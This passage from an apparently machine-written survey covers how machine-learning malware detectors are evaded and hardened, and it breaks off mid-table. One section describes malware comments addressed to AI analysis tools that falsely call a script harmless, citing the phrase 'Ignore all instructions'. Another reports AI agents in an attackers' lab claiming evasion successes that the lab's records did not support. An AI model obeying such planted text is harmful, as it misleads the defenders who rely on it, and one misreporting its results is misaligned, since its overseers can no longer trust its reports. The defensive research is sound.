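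Scano and colleagues also submitted altered apps to VirusTotal, using up to ten queries per app. On average, 27% of the engines flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. Giving the apps a new digital signature without changing anything else reduced the share to 22%, so the new signature accounted for about a third of the drop. The attack took only about a minute per app, and in the team's laboratory tests, altered apps were only 0.65% larger than the originals.

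Attackers can also evade detectors that monitor a program as it runs. Digregorio and colleagues attacked two neural networks that detect malware from the sequence of system calls recorded in a sandbox. The attacker could only add calls, since removing one might break the malware. An average of 27 extra calls was enough to evade detection, and the altered programs kept their original behaviour in 89% of cases. The researchers call these experiments preliminary. They tested only two detectors of one type, and a product that also examined the file itself might still have caught the malware.

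### Whether an ageing detector is easier to evade

An aging detector misses more malware, and attackers might also find it easier to disguise the malware it still catches. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, from May 2026, examines this with KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. One part has 78,137 apps run on real phones, and the other has 63,991 run on an emulator.

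The researchers compared three ways of using a detector:

- Same-year: train on some of the apps from one year, such as 2012, and test on the rest of that year.
- Cross-year: train on 2012 alone and test on other years without any update.
- Expanding-window: train on everything from 2008 to 2012 and test on later years, then add 2013 and repeat.

They tested seven kinds of model, including random forests and several neural networks, by attacking them indirectly through a substitute. For each training set, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, as the substitute. They altered feature vectors to mislead it, then gave the same vectors to the seven detectors. The main attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the substitute's gradient to find the most damaging direction of change and takes one step in that direction.

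The main measure is accuracy under attack, the share of apps that a detector still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them. The loss is the drop in this accuracy between the same-year test and a test on apps from a later year, so a drop from 0.70 to 0.60 would be a loss of 0.10. The loss grew with the time between training and testing, with rank correlations from 0.56 to 0.76 across the two collections and two types of feature.

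This does not by itself show that old models are easier to fool, because accuracy under attack also falls when a detector makes more mistakes on unaltered apps. The researchers found that accuracy under attack fell more steeply than accuracy on unaltered apps in several settings, but not all, especially for static features and early training years.

They conclude that retraining on all earlier years reduces the loss without removing it. Their averages for the main attack support this for static features only:

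| Features and collection | Training data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Loss from same-year test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, phones | One year | 0.861 | 0.596 | 0.096 | 18.2% |
| Static, phones | All years so far | 0.874 | 0.615 | 0.014 | 23.6% |
| Static, emulator | One year | 0.807 | 0.498 | 0.105 | 22.2% |
| Static, emulator | All years so far | 0.827 | 0.563 | 0.036 | 25.6% |
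| Run-time, phones | One year | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.169 | 0.2% |
| Run-time, phones | All years so far | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.187 | 2.6% |
| Run-time, emulator | One year | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.180 | 0.3% |
| Run-time, emulator | All years so far | 0.605 | 0.572 | 0.227 | 3.1% |

With run-time features, the retrained models were less accurate and lost more. Attack success was higher after retraining in all four pairs. When the researchers trained on only the latest three years, or on a smaller sample of the full history, attack success was also higher than in the cross-year tests. This may be because the substitute was retrained too and imitated its targets better.

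Small differences in this table deserve little weight. An attack cannot lower accuracy by more than its success rate, so accuracy under attack in the first row should be at least 0.861 − 0.182 = 0.679. The study reports 0.596, which may be because the two measures cover different apps. The emulator sample meant to match the size of one year's training data also had 3,668 apps, compared with 2,220, so the averages may not cover the same years.

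The researchers acknowledge wider limits to the study. They built no altered apps, so some of their vectors may not match any working program. A stronger attacker, or one who queried the detectors, might have found different weaknesses. The researchers describe the link between age and vulnerability as an association in one dataset, not proof that drift causes vulnerability.

McFadden and colleagues provide separate evidence from newer apps and an attacker who does query the target. The table shows how the attacker's success changed as the malware became newer than the detector's training data. The last column gives the share of malware that detectors trained on 2021 apps missed without any attack.

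| Age of detector | Learned attack | Random changes | Missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 70.0% | 46.2% | 35.6% |
| One year | 78.7% | 58.9% | 63.8% |
| Two years | 89.4% | 77.1% | 86.6% |
| Three years | 95.4% | 87.6% | 95.0% |

After three years, even random changes defeated most of the remaining detections, probably because they were so close to the threshold that almost any change could reverse them. But few detections were left. Out of 1,000 malicious apps, a same-year detector catches about 644, and at a 70% success rate the attack would hide about 450 of them. A three-year-old detector catches about 50, and the attack would hide 48. These figures are rough because the researchers attacked only malware that all seven detectors had caught. They suggest that old detectors are easier to evade, but that attackers gain more from evading new ones.

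Ordinary retraining helped much less against the attack than against drift. When McFadden and colleagues updated the detectors every month with 400 new labels, AUT for F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.50, but average attack success over the same three years fell only from 93.9% to 88.5%. Lowering attack success further required training on evasive files, which has its own drawbacks.

### How a robustness test goes wrong

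A detector can look strong only because the attack used to test it is weak. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* included a second attack that estimates useful changes by trial and error. It never succeeded, because rounding the features to valid values erased its changes, which the researchers discovered by counting how many survived. Another safeguard is to try the attack on a detector with a known weakness. The study with the 13% result for Windows programs also tested its attack on MalConv, an older model that reads raw bytes, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The low rate on the study's own detector was therefore not simply due to a broken attack.

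A fixed attack causes a similar error. If a tester makes evasive files for one model and reuses them on its replacement, the new model may pass only because nobody has attacked it. McFadden and colleagues found that files that had evaded the substitute model evaded the real detector 43.3% of the time, compared with 78.8% when the attacker could keep adjusting them. Their test of monthly retraining used attackers that were trained at the start and never updated, so the 88.5% may be too low. Jurečková and colleagues ran a new attack against each new version of a detector, and evasion rates still reached 90% in tests that included models retrained once on evasive files.

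A tester who doesn't check that altered malware still works may count broken programs as successful evasions. Scano and colleagues examined 50 altered apps released by the developers of the ADE attack. All 50 installed, but only 20 ran without errors and only 8 kept their original behaviour.

Old data and old targets also inflate the results. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report that 98.35% of their altered files in one collection evaded a model trained on the 2018 EMBER data. That model had caught only 42.1% of the original files, so more than half needed no alteration. In the other collection, the evasion rate was 92.20% and the model had caught 73.4% of the originals. Success against such a target may also be weak evidence of success against current products. Košťál and Jureček cite an earlier attack that evaded an EMBER model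 53.84% of the time but commercial antivirus products only 2.31% on average. A tester should attack a detector trained on recent files and count only the malware that it caught before the attack.

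## Making a detector harder to evade

Most defences against evasion train the model on evasive files, restrict how it can use its features, or combine it with other detectors. Each of them misses more malware, raises more false alarms or takes more computing time, and each works best against the changes its designers anticipated.

### Training on evasive files

Adversarial training adds evasive versions of malware to the training data, labelled as malware. McFadden and colleagues express its aim as a min-max problem:

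min over θ of E[ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a file's features and y for its true class. Δ(x) contains every version of the file that the attacker can produce with the allowed changes. L is the training loss, which is high when the verdict is wrong. The inner maximum is the highest loss among these versions, and training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of this maximum across files.

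Suppose a model gives a malicious file a 0.9 probability of being malware, and gives two altered versions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. With a logarithmic loss, the original file contributes −ln 0.9 = 0.11 in ordinary training. Adversarial training uses the version with the highest loss, which contributes −ln 0.2 = 1.61, so the update concentrates on the version that evades detection. Nobody can check every version of a real program, so an attack program searches for versions with high loss, and the model isn't trained against those the search misses.

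McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker with full access to the detector, collected all the evasive versions it found while learning, and retrained the detector on them. They repeated the process with an older attack, APG, which always adds the piece of code that lowers the score most. Before hardening, the detectors had an average F1 of 80.4% in the first test month and an AUT for F1 of 0.267 over three years.

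| | Hardened against APG | Hardened against REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| Success of APG | 35.6% | 16.3% |
| Success of REPLICANT | 62.4% | 9.9% |
| F1 in the first test month | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| AUT for F1 over three years | 0.278 | 0.295 |

Training against REPLICANT gave better protection even from APG, an attack the detectors had not been trained on. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of REPLICANT's attacks, since it tries many combinations as it learns, while APG makes the same greedy choices each time.

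Results for individual detectors varied widely around these averages. After training against REPLICANT, APG still succeeded 51.2% of the time against HCC but only 3.7% against the random forest. First-month F1 fell from 78.7% to 60.8% for SecSVM and hardly changed for DeepDrebin. As in the rest of their study, McFadden and colleagues calculated the effects of the changes without rebuilding the apps.

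### Whether the contest settles

Jurečková and colleagues describe the contest between defender and attacker as a bilevel problem, in which the defender chooses a model knowing that the attacker will respond to it. They approximate the solution by repeatedly alternating two steps. The attacker alters the training malware until it evades the current model, and then the defender retrains on all the evasive files found so far. They tested random forests with EMBER features on three Windows malware families, one at a time.

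| Family | Evasion rate, no hardening | After one round | After repeated rounds | New evasive files in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |

Robustness improved unevenly. One round of retraining barely helped with DCRat, and the attacker found a full batch of new evasive files three times before its success rate fell sharply. For Strab, the number of new evasive files fell to 25 and then rose to 99. Evading the final Strab model took 3,118 queries, up from an average of 31 at the start. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall, and for Strab it rose from 90% to 98%.

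Jurečková and colleagues conclude that the contest reached a practical equilibrium, where neither side gains much from another move. But the experiment was small. Each family had 250 malicious files, and the percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50, so the 1.9% is a single file. Finding no evasions in 50 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also write that Mokes reached zero evasion by the fourth round, but their table lists four new evasive files in that round.

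When McFadden and colleagues kept the amount of attacker training constant, the supply of new evasive files collapsed after five rounds. When they doubled the training every five rounds, the attacker kept finding new ones through all 15. A shortage of new evasive files can therefore mean that the attacker has stopped searching hard enough. Hardening lowered attack success in both studies, but the contest between attacker and detector stabilized only for a particular attack, set of changes and amount of effort.

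### Known evasions and new ones

McFadden and colleagues tested how well hardening carries over to unfamiliar changes. They hardened the detectors using half of the available code additions, then gave the attacker the other half in steps. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had only the half used for hardening, and 91.3% of the time when it had the full set. The new additions undid nearly all of the protection even though they, like the earlier ones, were pieces of code from harmless apps.

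Larger changes can have the same effect as new ones. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* trained an image-based Windows detector on slightly altered pixel values, and the best versions let through 2–5% of attacks of that size. When the attacker could change each pixel four times as much, one of these versions let through an average of 70%, at a false-positive rate of 2%. Training with the larger changes lowered this to 9%, but also reduced recall on unaltered malware by 10–16%.

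The evidence for adversarial training comes from attacks that combine familiar changes in new ways, such as APG's attacks on detectors hardened with REPLICANT. Adversarial training also slightly raised average F1 over three years of ordinary drift, though not for every detector. *Phantomware* argues that training on structurally varied malware teaches a detector more general traits than training on specific evasions. It also criticises the test of an earlier defence, EXE-scanner, because the same attacks produced both the training and the test files. A developer can avoid this mistake by reserving one whole type of change for the test.

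### Scores that additions cannot lower

Harmless-looking features can still lower a file's malware score in an adversarially trained model. A monotone model prevents this because increasing a feature's value never lowers the score. A linear model is monotone if it has no negative weights. The following invented detector flags an app if its score is at least 1.0.

| Feature | Ordinary weight | Monotone weight |
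|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Starts when the phone starts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses a common advertising service | −0.9 | 0 |

A malicious app with the first two features scores 1.7 in both models. If its author adds the advertising service, the ordinary score drops to 0.8 and the app passes, but the monotone score stays at 1.7 because added features can never lower it. Removing or rewriting features can still evade both models. If the author drops the text-message feature, or replaces it with an equivalent that the models do not recognise, both scores fall to 0.5.

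A monotone model can also raise false alarms that an ordinary model avoids, because it cannot use evidence that an app is harmless. In the example, a legitimate messaging app with all three features scores 0.8 in the ordinary model, which correctly passes it, and 1.7 in the monotone model, which flags it as malware.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that this protection depends on the features as well as the model. In the notation of the previous section, if f is monotone and no allowed change t lowers any feature, then φ(h(z, t)) ≥ φ(z) and so f(φ(h(z, t))) ≥ f(φ(z)). If the detector flags the original file, meaning f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, it therefore flags the changed file too. When the attacker can only add content, features that record whether something is present never decrease, but features that record proportions can, because adding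 text lowers the share of every character that the new text lacks.

EMBER's features include such proportions, and a monotone model that used them was easier to evade than an ordinary one. In the table, robustness is the share of 200 detected malicious files that were still detected after all eight attacks had been tried on them.

| Detector with EMBER features | ROC-AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
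| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest without features that known attacks had lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

ERDALT is Gimenez and colleagues' attempt to handle some rewrites. If an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent, the count for the old call falls by 1 and the count for the new one rises by 1, so their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns combinations of features, such as this sum, that example attacks never lower, and passes them to a monotone network. The guarantee holds only if training covers every change the attacker can make and each change always shifts the features by the same amount.

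A simpler method, removing every feature that a known attack had lowered, did better in this test. It stopped all the attacks and reduced the random forest's ROC-AUC by one point. That result also depends on the known attacks, which all came from one software package and were limited to 60 seconds each. Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features by hand that an attacker without the source code would find hard to lower. With these features, monotone boosted trees resisted every attack but had a ROC-AUC of only 76.2%. Ordinary boosted trees resisted 99% of attacks and had a ROC-AUC of 92.3%, so the choice of features provided most of the protection.

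### The price of monotone protection on recent Android malware

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a model meant to reduce the drawbacks of monotone detection. Linear models and ordinary neural networks for Android features first add up the contributions of all the features in an app, so harmless features can cancel out suspicious ones. MalSets represents each feature as 200 numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position across all the app's features. If a suspicious call has 0.9 in one position, adding features with 0.1 and 0.2 there leaves the maximum at 0.9, while adding one with 1.1 raises it. The model then combines the 200 maxima using only non-negative weights, so adding features cannot lower the final score.

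The test used the same Hypercube periods and 400 labels a month as the AURORA evaluation of confidence scores. The attack column shows results under APG, with full knowledge of the model and up to 100 additions per app. For the last two columns, the attacker altered all the malware, and the altered apps also entered the monthly updates. The attacker either stopped when an app passed as benign or continued until the model was also confident enough not to send the app for labelling.

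| Detector | F1, no attack (%) | Attack success (%) | F1, attacker stops at evasion (%) | F1, attacker also avoids labelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drebin, monotone | 23.6 | 0 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Boosted trees, monotone | 23.9 | 0 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| DeepDrebin, monotone | 13.1 | 0 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
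| DRMD | 43.6 | 100 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| MalSets without the monotone constraint | 48.1 | 96.5 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

MalSets matches DeepDrebin without an attack and far exceeds the other monotone detectors. But its F1 without an attack is a fifth lower than that of the same design without the monotone constraint, and DRMD also does better than MalSets when nobody attacks. If attackers only try to evade detection, labelling their altered apps brings the unconstrained version back to within two points of MalSets. The constraint helps more against attackers who also avoid having their apps labelled, where the gap is eight points.

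The zeros in the attack column follow from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly. These results do not cover removals, obfuscation or attackers who corrupt the training data, which Herzog and colleagues leave out of scope. The detector also makes many mistakes without any attack, with an F1 of 38.4%.

Part of MalSets' advantage comes from encoding every feature string in an app with a general text encoder, instead of using a fixed list of 10,000 features chosen in training. If a harmless app contains all the features of a malicious app that the model takes as input, a monotone model must score it at least as high, so it cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. This conflict affected 32% of malware with the 10,000-feature list and 3% with all strings. Using every string raised F1 from 35.0% to 38.4%, but a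 fixed list of 100,000 features gave 38.6%. The F1 gain therefore seems to come from using more features, not from recognising ones that appeared after training. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that new features hardly matter.

### Certificates from a vote

Monotone models resist additions of any size. Another approach, randomized smoothing, aims to guarantee the verdict against any change to the features up to a certain size. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, make 50 random variants of a file's EMBER features by blanking some groups of features and adding noise to part of the rest. The majority verdict on these variants decides the result. From the vote they calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of how often random variants get the majority verdict. If p is above 0.5, they certify a radius:

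R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. In their example, 90 of 100 variants count as malware and σ is 0.3. They put p at about 0.78, which gives a radius of about 0.23. Any feature vector closer than that to the original should get the same verdict.

Malware authors have no reason to keep their changes this small. EMBER's features include the file size, and Giri and colleagues describe no rescaling, so a single extra byte could move the vector by 1, well outside the radius. The formula also comes from a method that adds normally distributed noise to every feature, so the guarantee is doubtful when some features get no noise and others are blanked.

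Giri and colleagues tested smoothing on malware altered by a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. The unprotected model still caught 99.80% of the altered malware and the smoothed model 99.86%, so there was almost no evasion to prevent. Smoothing made a clear difference only when they also corrupted the features directly. With 40% of the feature groups corrupted, recall was 84.1% without smoothing and 99.6% with it. This is evidence that smoothing resists random corruption, but the experiment does not settle whether it stops real attackers, who choose their changes. Smoothing did not reduce accuracy on unaltered files, but it requires 50 predictions per file instead of one.

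### Putting rules in front of a model

Commercial antivirus products usually combine several detectors in layers. The first layer is often a set of signatures written as rules, and files that match no rule go on to a learned model. A file that gets a verdict from one layer never reaches the later ones, and developers can also leave such files out of the later layers' training data.

In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) removed the malware that public rules caught, 24% of the malware in their training data, and trained a model only on what remained. They compared the combination of rules and this model against a model trained on all the data and used without rules. With boosted trees and a 1% false-positive rate, the combination did about as well on current files and better on files from three months later.

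The combination also resisted attacks that insert content from harmless programs. The insertions didn't remove the patterns that the rules match, and some of the inserted content itself matched a rule. The drawback was that the false positive rate couldn't go below about 0.9%, because a rule has no threshold that an operator can raise.

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by discarding every rule that flagged goodware in the training data. Their system, OBELISK, has 236 rules, a boosted-tree model that uses static features and a neural network that processes reports from an emulator. In the standard version, the rules alone stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker avoided content that matched them. Both figures may be too high because the researchers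 collected the rules in April 2025 and the malware in 2022, so analysts may have written some of the rules after studying the same malware.

The standard version runs the emulator on every file that the first two layers do not flag, so it takes at least four seconds per file on average. Faster versions stop early if the static model classifies a file as malicious or harmless with high confidence. The quickest version to train still caught about 96% of unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Its last layer trained on only 3,373 reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard version.

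This filtering made evasion easier in two ways. Attackers could avoid the emulator if the static model confidently scored their file as harmless. The last layer, trained on so few reports, also stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The standard version was the most robust against nearly every type of attacker. Attacks could still slow it down, because emulating each file that got past the first two layers took about eight seconds.

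The 2025 comparison added the rules and shrank the model's training set at the same time. The most robust system in 2026 also had rules but trained its models on all the data, so the earlier gain in robustness probably came from the rules. This may be why the two studies seem to disagree about training later layers on less data. Neither study attacked a model that analyses behaviour directly, so the protection from OBELISK's last layer could be weaker than it appears.

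### Hardening a detector that has to keep learning

A hardened detector still needs updates as malware changes, and those updates can weaken the hardening. McFadden and colleagues followed the same seven detectors for three years under five policies:

| Policy | AUT for F1 | Success of attacker with full access | Success of attacker who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
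| 400 new labels a month | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once, no updates | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then 400 labels a month | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| 400 labels and one round of hardening a month | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Hardening alone left the detectors poor at catching new malware, and ordinary updates then eroded their resistance to evasion. Adding a round of adversarial training to every update preserved both detection of new malware and resistance to evasion. However, these attackers never adapted to the hardened detectors. In the 15-round test, a newly trained attacker with full access succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the unchanging attacker here. The test periods differ, but the monthly policy would probably also look weaker against attackers who kept learning.

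The age of the malware used for hardening matters too. The image-based Windows detector combines labelled malware from March to May 2024 with 500 recent labelled files each month. Hardening it with altered versions of the recent malware cut the success of an attack on real programs from 13% to 5% and reduced recall by at most 4%. Adding altered versions of the older malware cut the attack's success only slightly further, to 3%, but reduced recall by 32–44% and raised the monthly computing time from about 15 minutes, for the original detector, to more than 18 hours. The researchers explain that the alterations are specific to each program, so the model learns little about new malware from altered versions of old malware.

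The monotone guarantee does not weaken with updates, because the constraint is built into every retrained version of the model. But accuracy still declines. MalSets lost 0.80 points of F1 a month even with new labels, almost the same as the 0.82 points lost by the version without the constraint.

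## How real malware authors adapt, and how fast

Attackers in laboratory studies usually face one detector and are limited to a fixed list of changes and perhaps 20 or 40 queries. Real malware authors have to get past whatever products their victims run, but they can change a file freely and test it as often as they like on a product they have bought. Most public evidence about them comes from security companies, which mainly see the attackers they catch and also sell the products they report on.

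### Checking files before release

Saul and colleagues cite earlier research which found that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners such as VirusTotal, then revise the code until no engine flags it. This resembles the black-box attacks that researchers run, with the number of engines that flag the file serving as a rough score. But uploading is risky for the developers, because security companies collect files submitted to VirusTotal.

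Attackers can avoid that drawback by using a private laboratory. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes one in which an attacker tested malware against endpoint detection products, which watch what programs do on a computer. One virtual machine ran Sophos' product, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third ran neither, as a control. The attacker used AI agents to write and test the tools, while a person reviewed the results and directed the next round. Together they produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 evasion techniques.

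The agents reported many failures at first and almost universal success after several rounds. Sophos found that the laboratory's records did not necessarily support this, and could not explain the discrepancy. Sophos linked the work to known ransomware and data theft operations. It discovered the laboratory because a test machine running a Sophos product sent alerts about the malware, so testing against a live product can also expose the attacker.

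Malware authors who check their files against several products try to evade all of them, whereas most laboratory attackers target one model. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) found that programs altered to evade MalConv, which reads raw bytes, were poor at evading other detectors. An author who revises a file until every scanner passes it would discard such programs. A test against one static model can therefore overstate the danger from a single attack and still understate what a patient author can achieve.

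### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Many laboratory attacks use the model's gradient to find the most damaging change. In 2023, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". They could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that others had described as real-world cases. It found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that it was unclear who would want to do the same maliciously.

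*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see the gradients of such a system, and its owner does not let them query it, so simple changes made blindly are more practical. Only part of this reasoning applies to malware detectors, because a malware author also lacks the gradients of a commercial product but can easily get verdicts from it.

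*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers that an attacker could replace the gradient with trial and error, by trying random nearby changes and keeping the best one. Gradients mainly reduce the number of attempts needed, and an attacker with a private laboratory can make many. The attacker in Sophos' case used repeated trials, and the strongest recent attack on Android detectors needed only the detector's verdicts. The 2023 observation may well still describe real attackers accurately, but it does little to reassure defenders. It gives testers a reason to include attacks that use only verdicts and to treat full-knowledge attacks as a worst case.

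### Malware that every scanner missed at first

EMBER2024 includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 evasive files that no VirusTotal engine flagged at first but at least five flagged a month or more later. When Joyce and colleagues tested their model on these files together with the 303,000 harmless files from the ordinary test set, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test.

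Some of that gap arises because malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only 2% of this one. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on malware's share, fell from 0.997 to 0.954, a real loss but a much smaller one than the drop to 0.57 suggests.

The results for models each trained on one file type show how much the malware share matters. The shares in this table are calculated from the published file counts.

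| File type | Evasive files | Malware in the test | Precision-recall area | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 32-bit | 3,225 | 1.8% | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 814 | 1.3% | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Windows, .NET | 805 | 2.6% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Android | 256 | 1.1% | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Linux | 386 | 11.4% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| PDF | 805 | 11.8% | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The Android and PDF models ranked files about equally well by ROC-AUC, yet their precision-recall areas were 0.24 and 0.78. Malware was about eleven times as common in the PDF test. The Android figure is also fragile. The model trained on all six file types scored 0.76 on the same 256 apps, although its ROC-AUC was lower. (The counts by type add up to 6,291, which is 24 fewer than the published total.)

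Joyce and colleagues selected these files because other detectors, some of which also use machine learning, had missed them, so a low score was likely. The result is still useful because it shows that a new static model misses some of the same malware that commercial engines miss, at least on their first scan. Developers can use the set to compare two models on difficult malware, as long as they test both on the same harmless files.

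The 6,315 selected files are weak evidence of how often evasion succeeds. The main dataset has fixed weekly quotas, so dividing 6,315 by its 1.6 million malicious files does not give the evasion rate for malware in circulation. The selection also excludes the most successful evasions, because a file had to eventually draw at least five detections to qualify.

The score also does not measure drift or an attack on this model. The evasive files come from all 64 weeks of collection, including the 52 weeks used for training. Malware authors could not have tested these files against the model because it did not exist yet.

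### AI-written malware in collections and in real intrusions

Language models could help malware authors produce new versions faster, and collections of AI-linked malware have grown quickly. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes 405 malicious files with some link to AI, gathered by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had appeared on customers' working computers, and the company's products blocked all of them.

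Most of the other 393 were demonstrations by researchers, samples that companies had uploaded to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product. Many of the demonstrations could not have harmed anyone. Some ransomware, for example, demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money.

One of the 12 files was in the collection only because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-themed lures, so 12 is not a count of AI-written malware. Most of the files belonged to FunkSec, a ransomware family that several researchers believe was written partly with a language model. The endpoint records covered only December 2024 to June 2025, so they were more than a year old when the report appeared. The company could look only for files already in its collection, so it would not have counted a miss if a new tool had gone unreported.

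Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how authors write malware but not how it behaves when it runs. One of the 12 files, a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations, supports this. Its valid digital signature at first kept static detection from flagging it, but the product blocked it after combining other evidence, including the rarity of the signer and the result of a sandbox run.

Between February 2025 and February 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf found 22,331 files in malware repositories that matched its rules for AI-related code. When collected, 39% had no detections from signature-based antivirus products. The company could link only 1.4% of the files to known attack groups. The 39% is not a rate of successful evasion, because the rules match traces such as tutorial-style comments and some of the programs could not run. In laboratory tests, the company's own machine-learning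 detector blocked most of a subset of the samples before they ran.

Casework avoids some of these problems because it starts with incidents at real organisations. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 cases that analysts had tagged for AI between July 2025 and June 2026, confirmed 34 and added four from other investigations. Attackers abused AI brands or products in 35 of these 38 cases, usually with a fake installer, and used AI as a tool in only three. In the clearest of those three, a developer and an AI coding agent built a remote-control program over several days, and behavioural detection flagged it as soon as it reached a monitored computer.

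Another 25 of the 86 cases were false alarms caused by harmless AI tools for programmers. This is drift in goodware. A coding agent that runs commands and downloads packages can look like an intruder to a detector trained before such tools became common. A tester who samples only new malware would miss this problem.

AI-written tools have nevertheless turned up in real attacks. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intrusion on 3 June 2026 in which the attacker ran a one-off script to map a company's network. The script still contained a placeholder server name, apparently copied unedited from a language model's answer. A signature for this exact script would be of little use because the same text will probably never appear again. But the script had to query the network for users and computers, and the logs recorded those queries.

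Attackers' skill still matters when they use AI. Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied traces that attackers had left of their AI use and found that beginners had limited success creating malicious tools, while experienced attackers built sophisticated ones. An average over all AI-written files could therefore hide the few most dangerous authors.

In the newest reports, attackers use AI for more than help with coding. Sophos had no confirmed case of an AI agent running an intrusion with little human involvement in the year to June 2026. In October, *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) reported an AI-powered operation with custom malware. By November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions with standard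 tools. These cases make the older telemetry a poor guide to late 2026, but they do not show how common such attacks have become. When an agent relies on standard tools, a file classifier may have no new malicious file to examine.

### Text written to mislead AI analysts

Some defenders now use a language model to judge a file from its text or its sandbox report, as Trident does. A few malware authors have responded by adding text meant to influence the model. This differs from packing and encryption, which hide the program itself. The added text does nothing when the malware runs, but a model may wrongly treat it as an instruction from the analyst.

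Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traced this technique through four malware families and 84 samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest was a small script that gave an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, addressed to AI tools, described the script as a harmless prime number generator. Over the next 15 months, that comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts by at least four actors.

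The trick is easy to copy, but copying is not evidence that it works well. In Cisco Talos' tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The model also has to be able to read the text, so defenders can search for it and treat it as a warning sign. Fetterman recommends continuing to use AI tools but building them to treat all text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

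The 84 samples are a minimum. The search tool behind the count applies up to 24 filters to file metadata, such as extracted text and sandbox records, without downloading the files (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). It could therefore miss a message that has unfamiliar wording or never appears in those records.

Combining detectors limits the damage that a misleading message in a sandbox report can do. In Trident, such a message could change the verdict only if the behavioural rules and the static model did not already agree. A system that relied on a language model alone would not have this protection.

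### The race as a sum of delays

A defender who retrains after seeing new malware is always responding to something already in use. The defender's total delay is:

D = time to notice + label + retrain + test + ship

Let A be the time the attacker needs to produce a working variant that passes the current detector. Suppose the attacker starts on a new variant only when the defender's update catches the old one. Each cycle then has D days in which the malware gets through and A days in which it does not, so the share of time it evades detection is:

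D / (D + A)

The following example compares an operator who updates a detector monthly with one who updates it daily. If new malware is equally likely to appear at any point between updates, half the interval passes on average before an analyst can select it.

| Step | Monthly updates (days) | Daily updates (days) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
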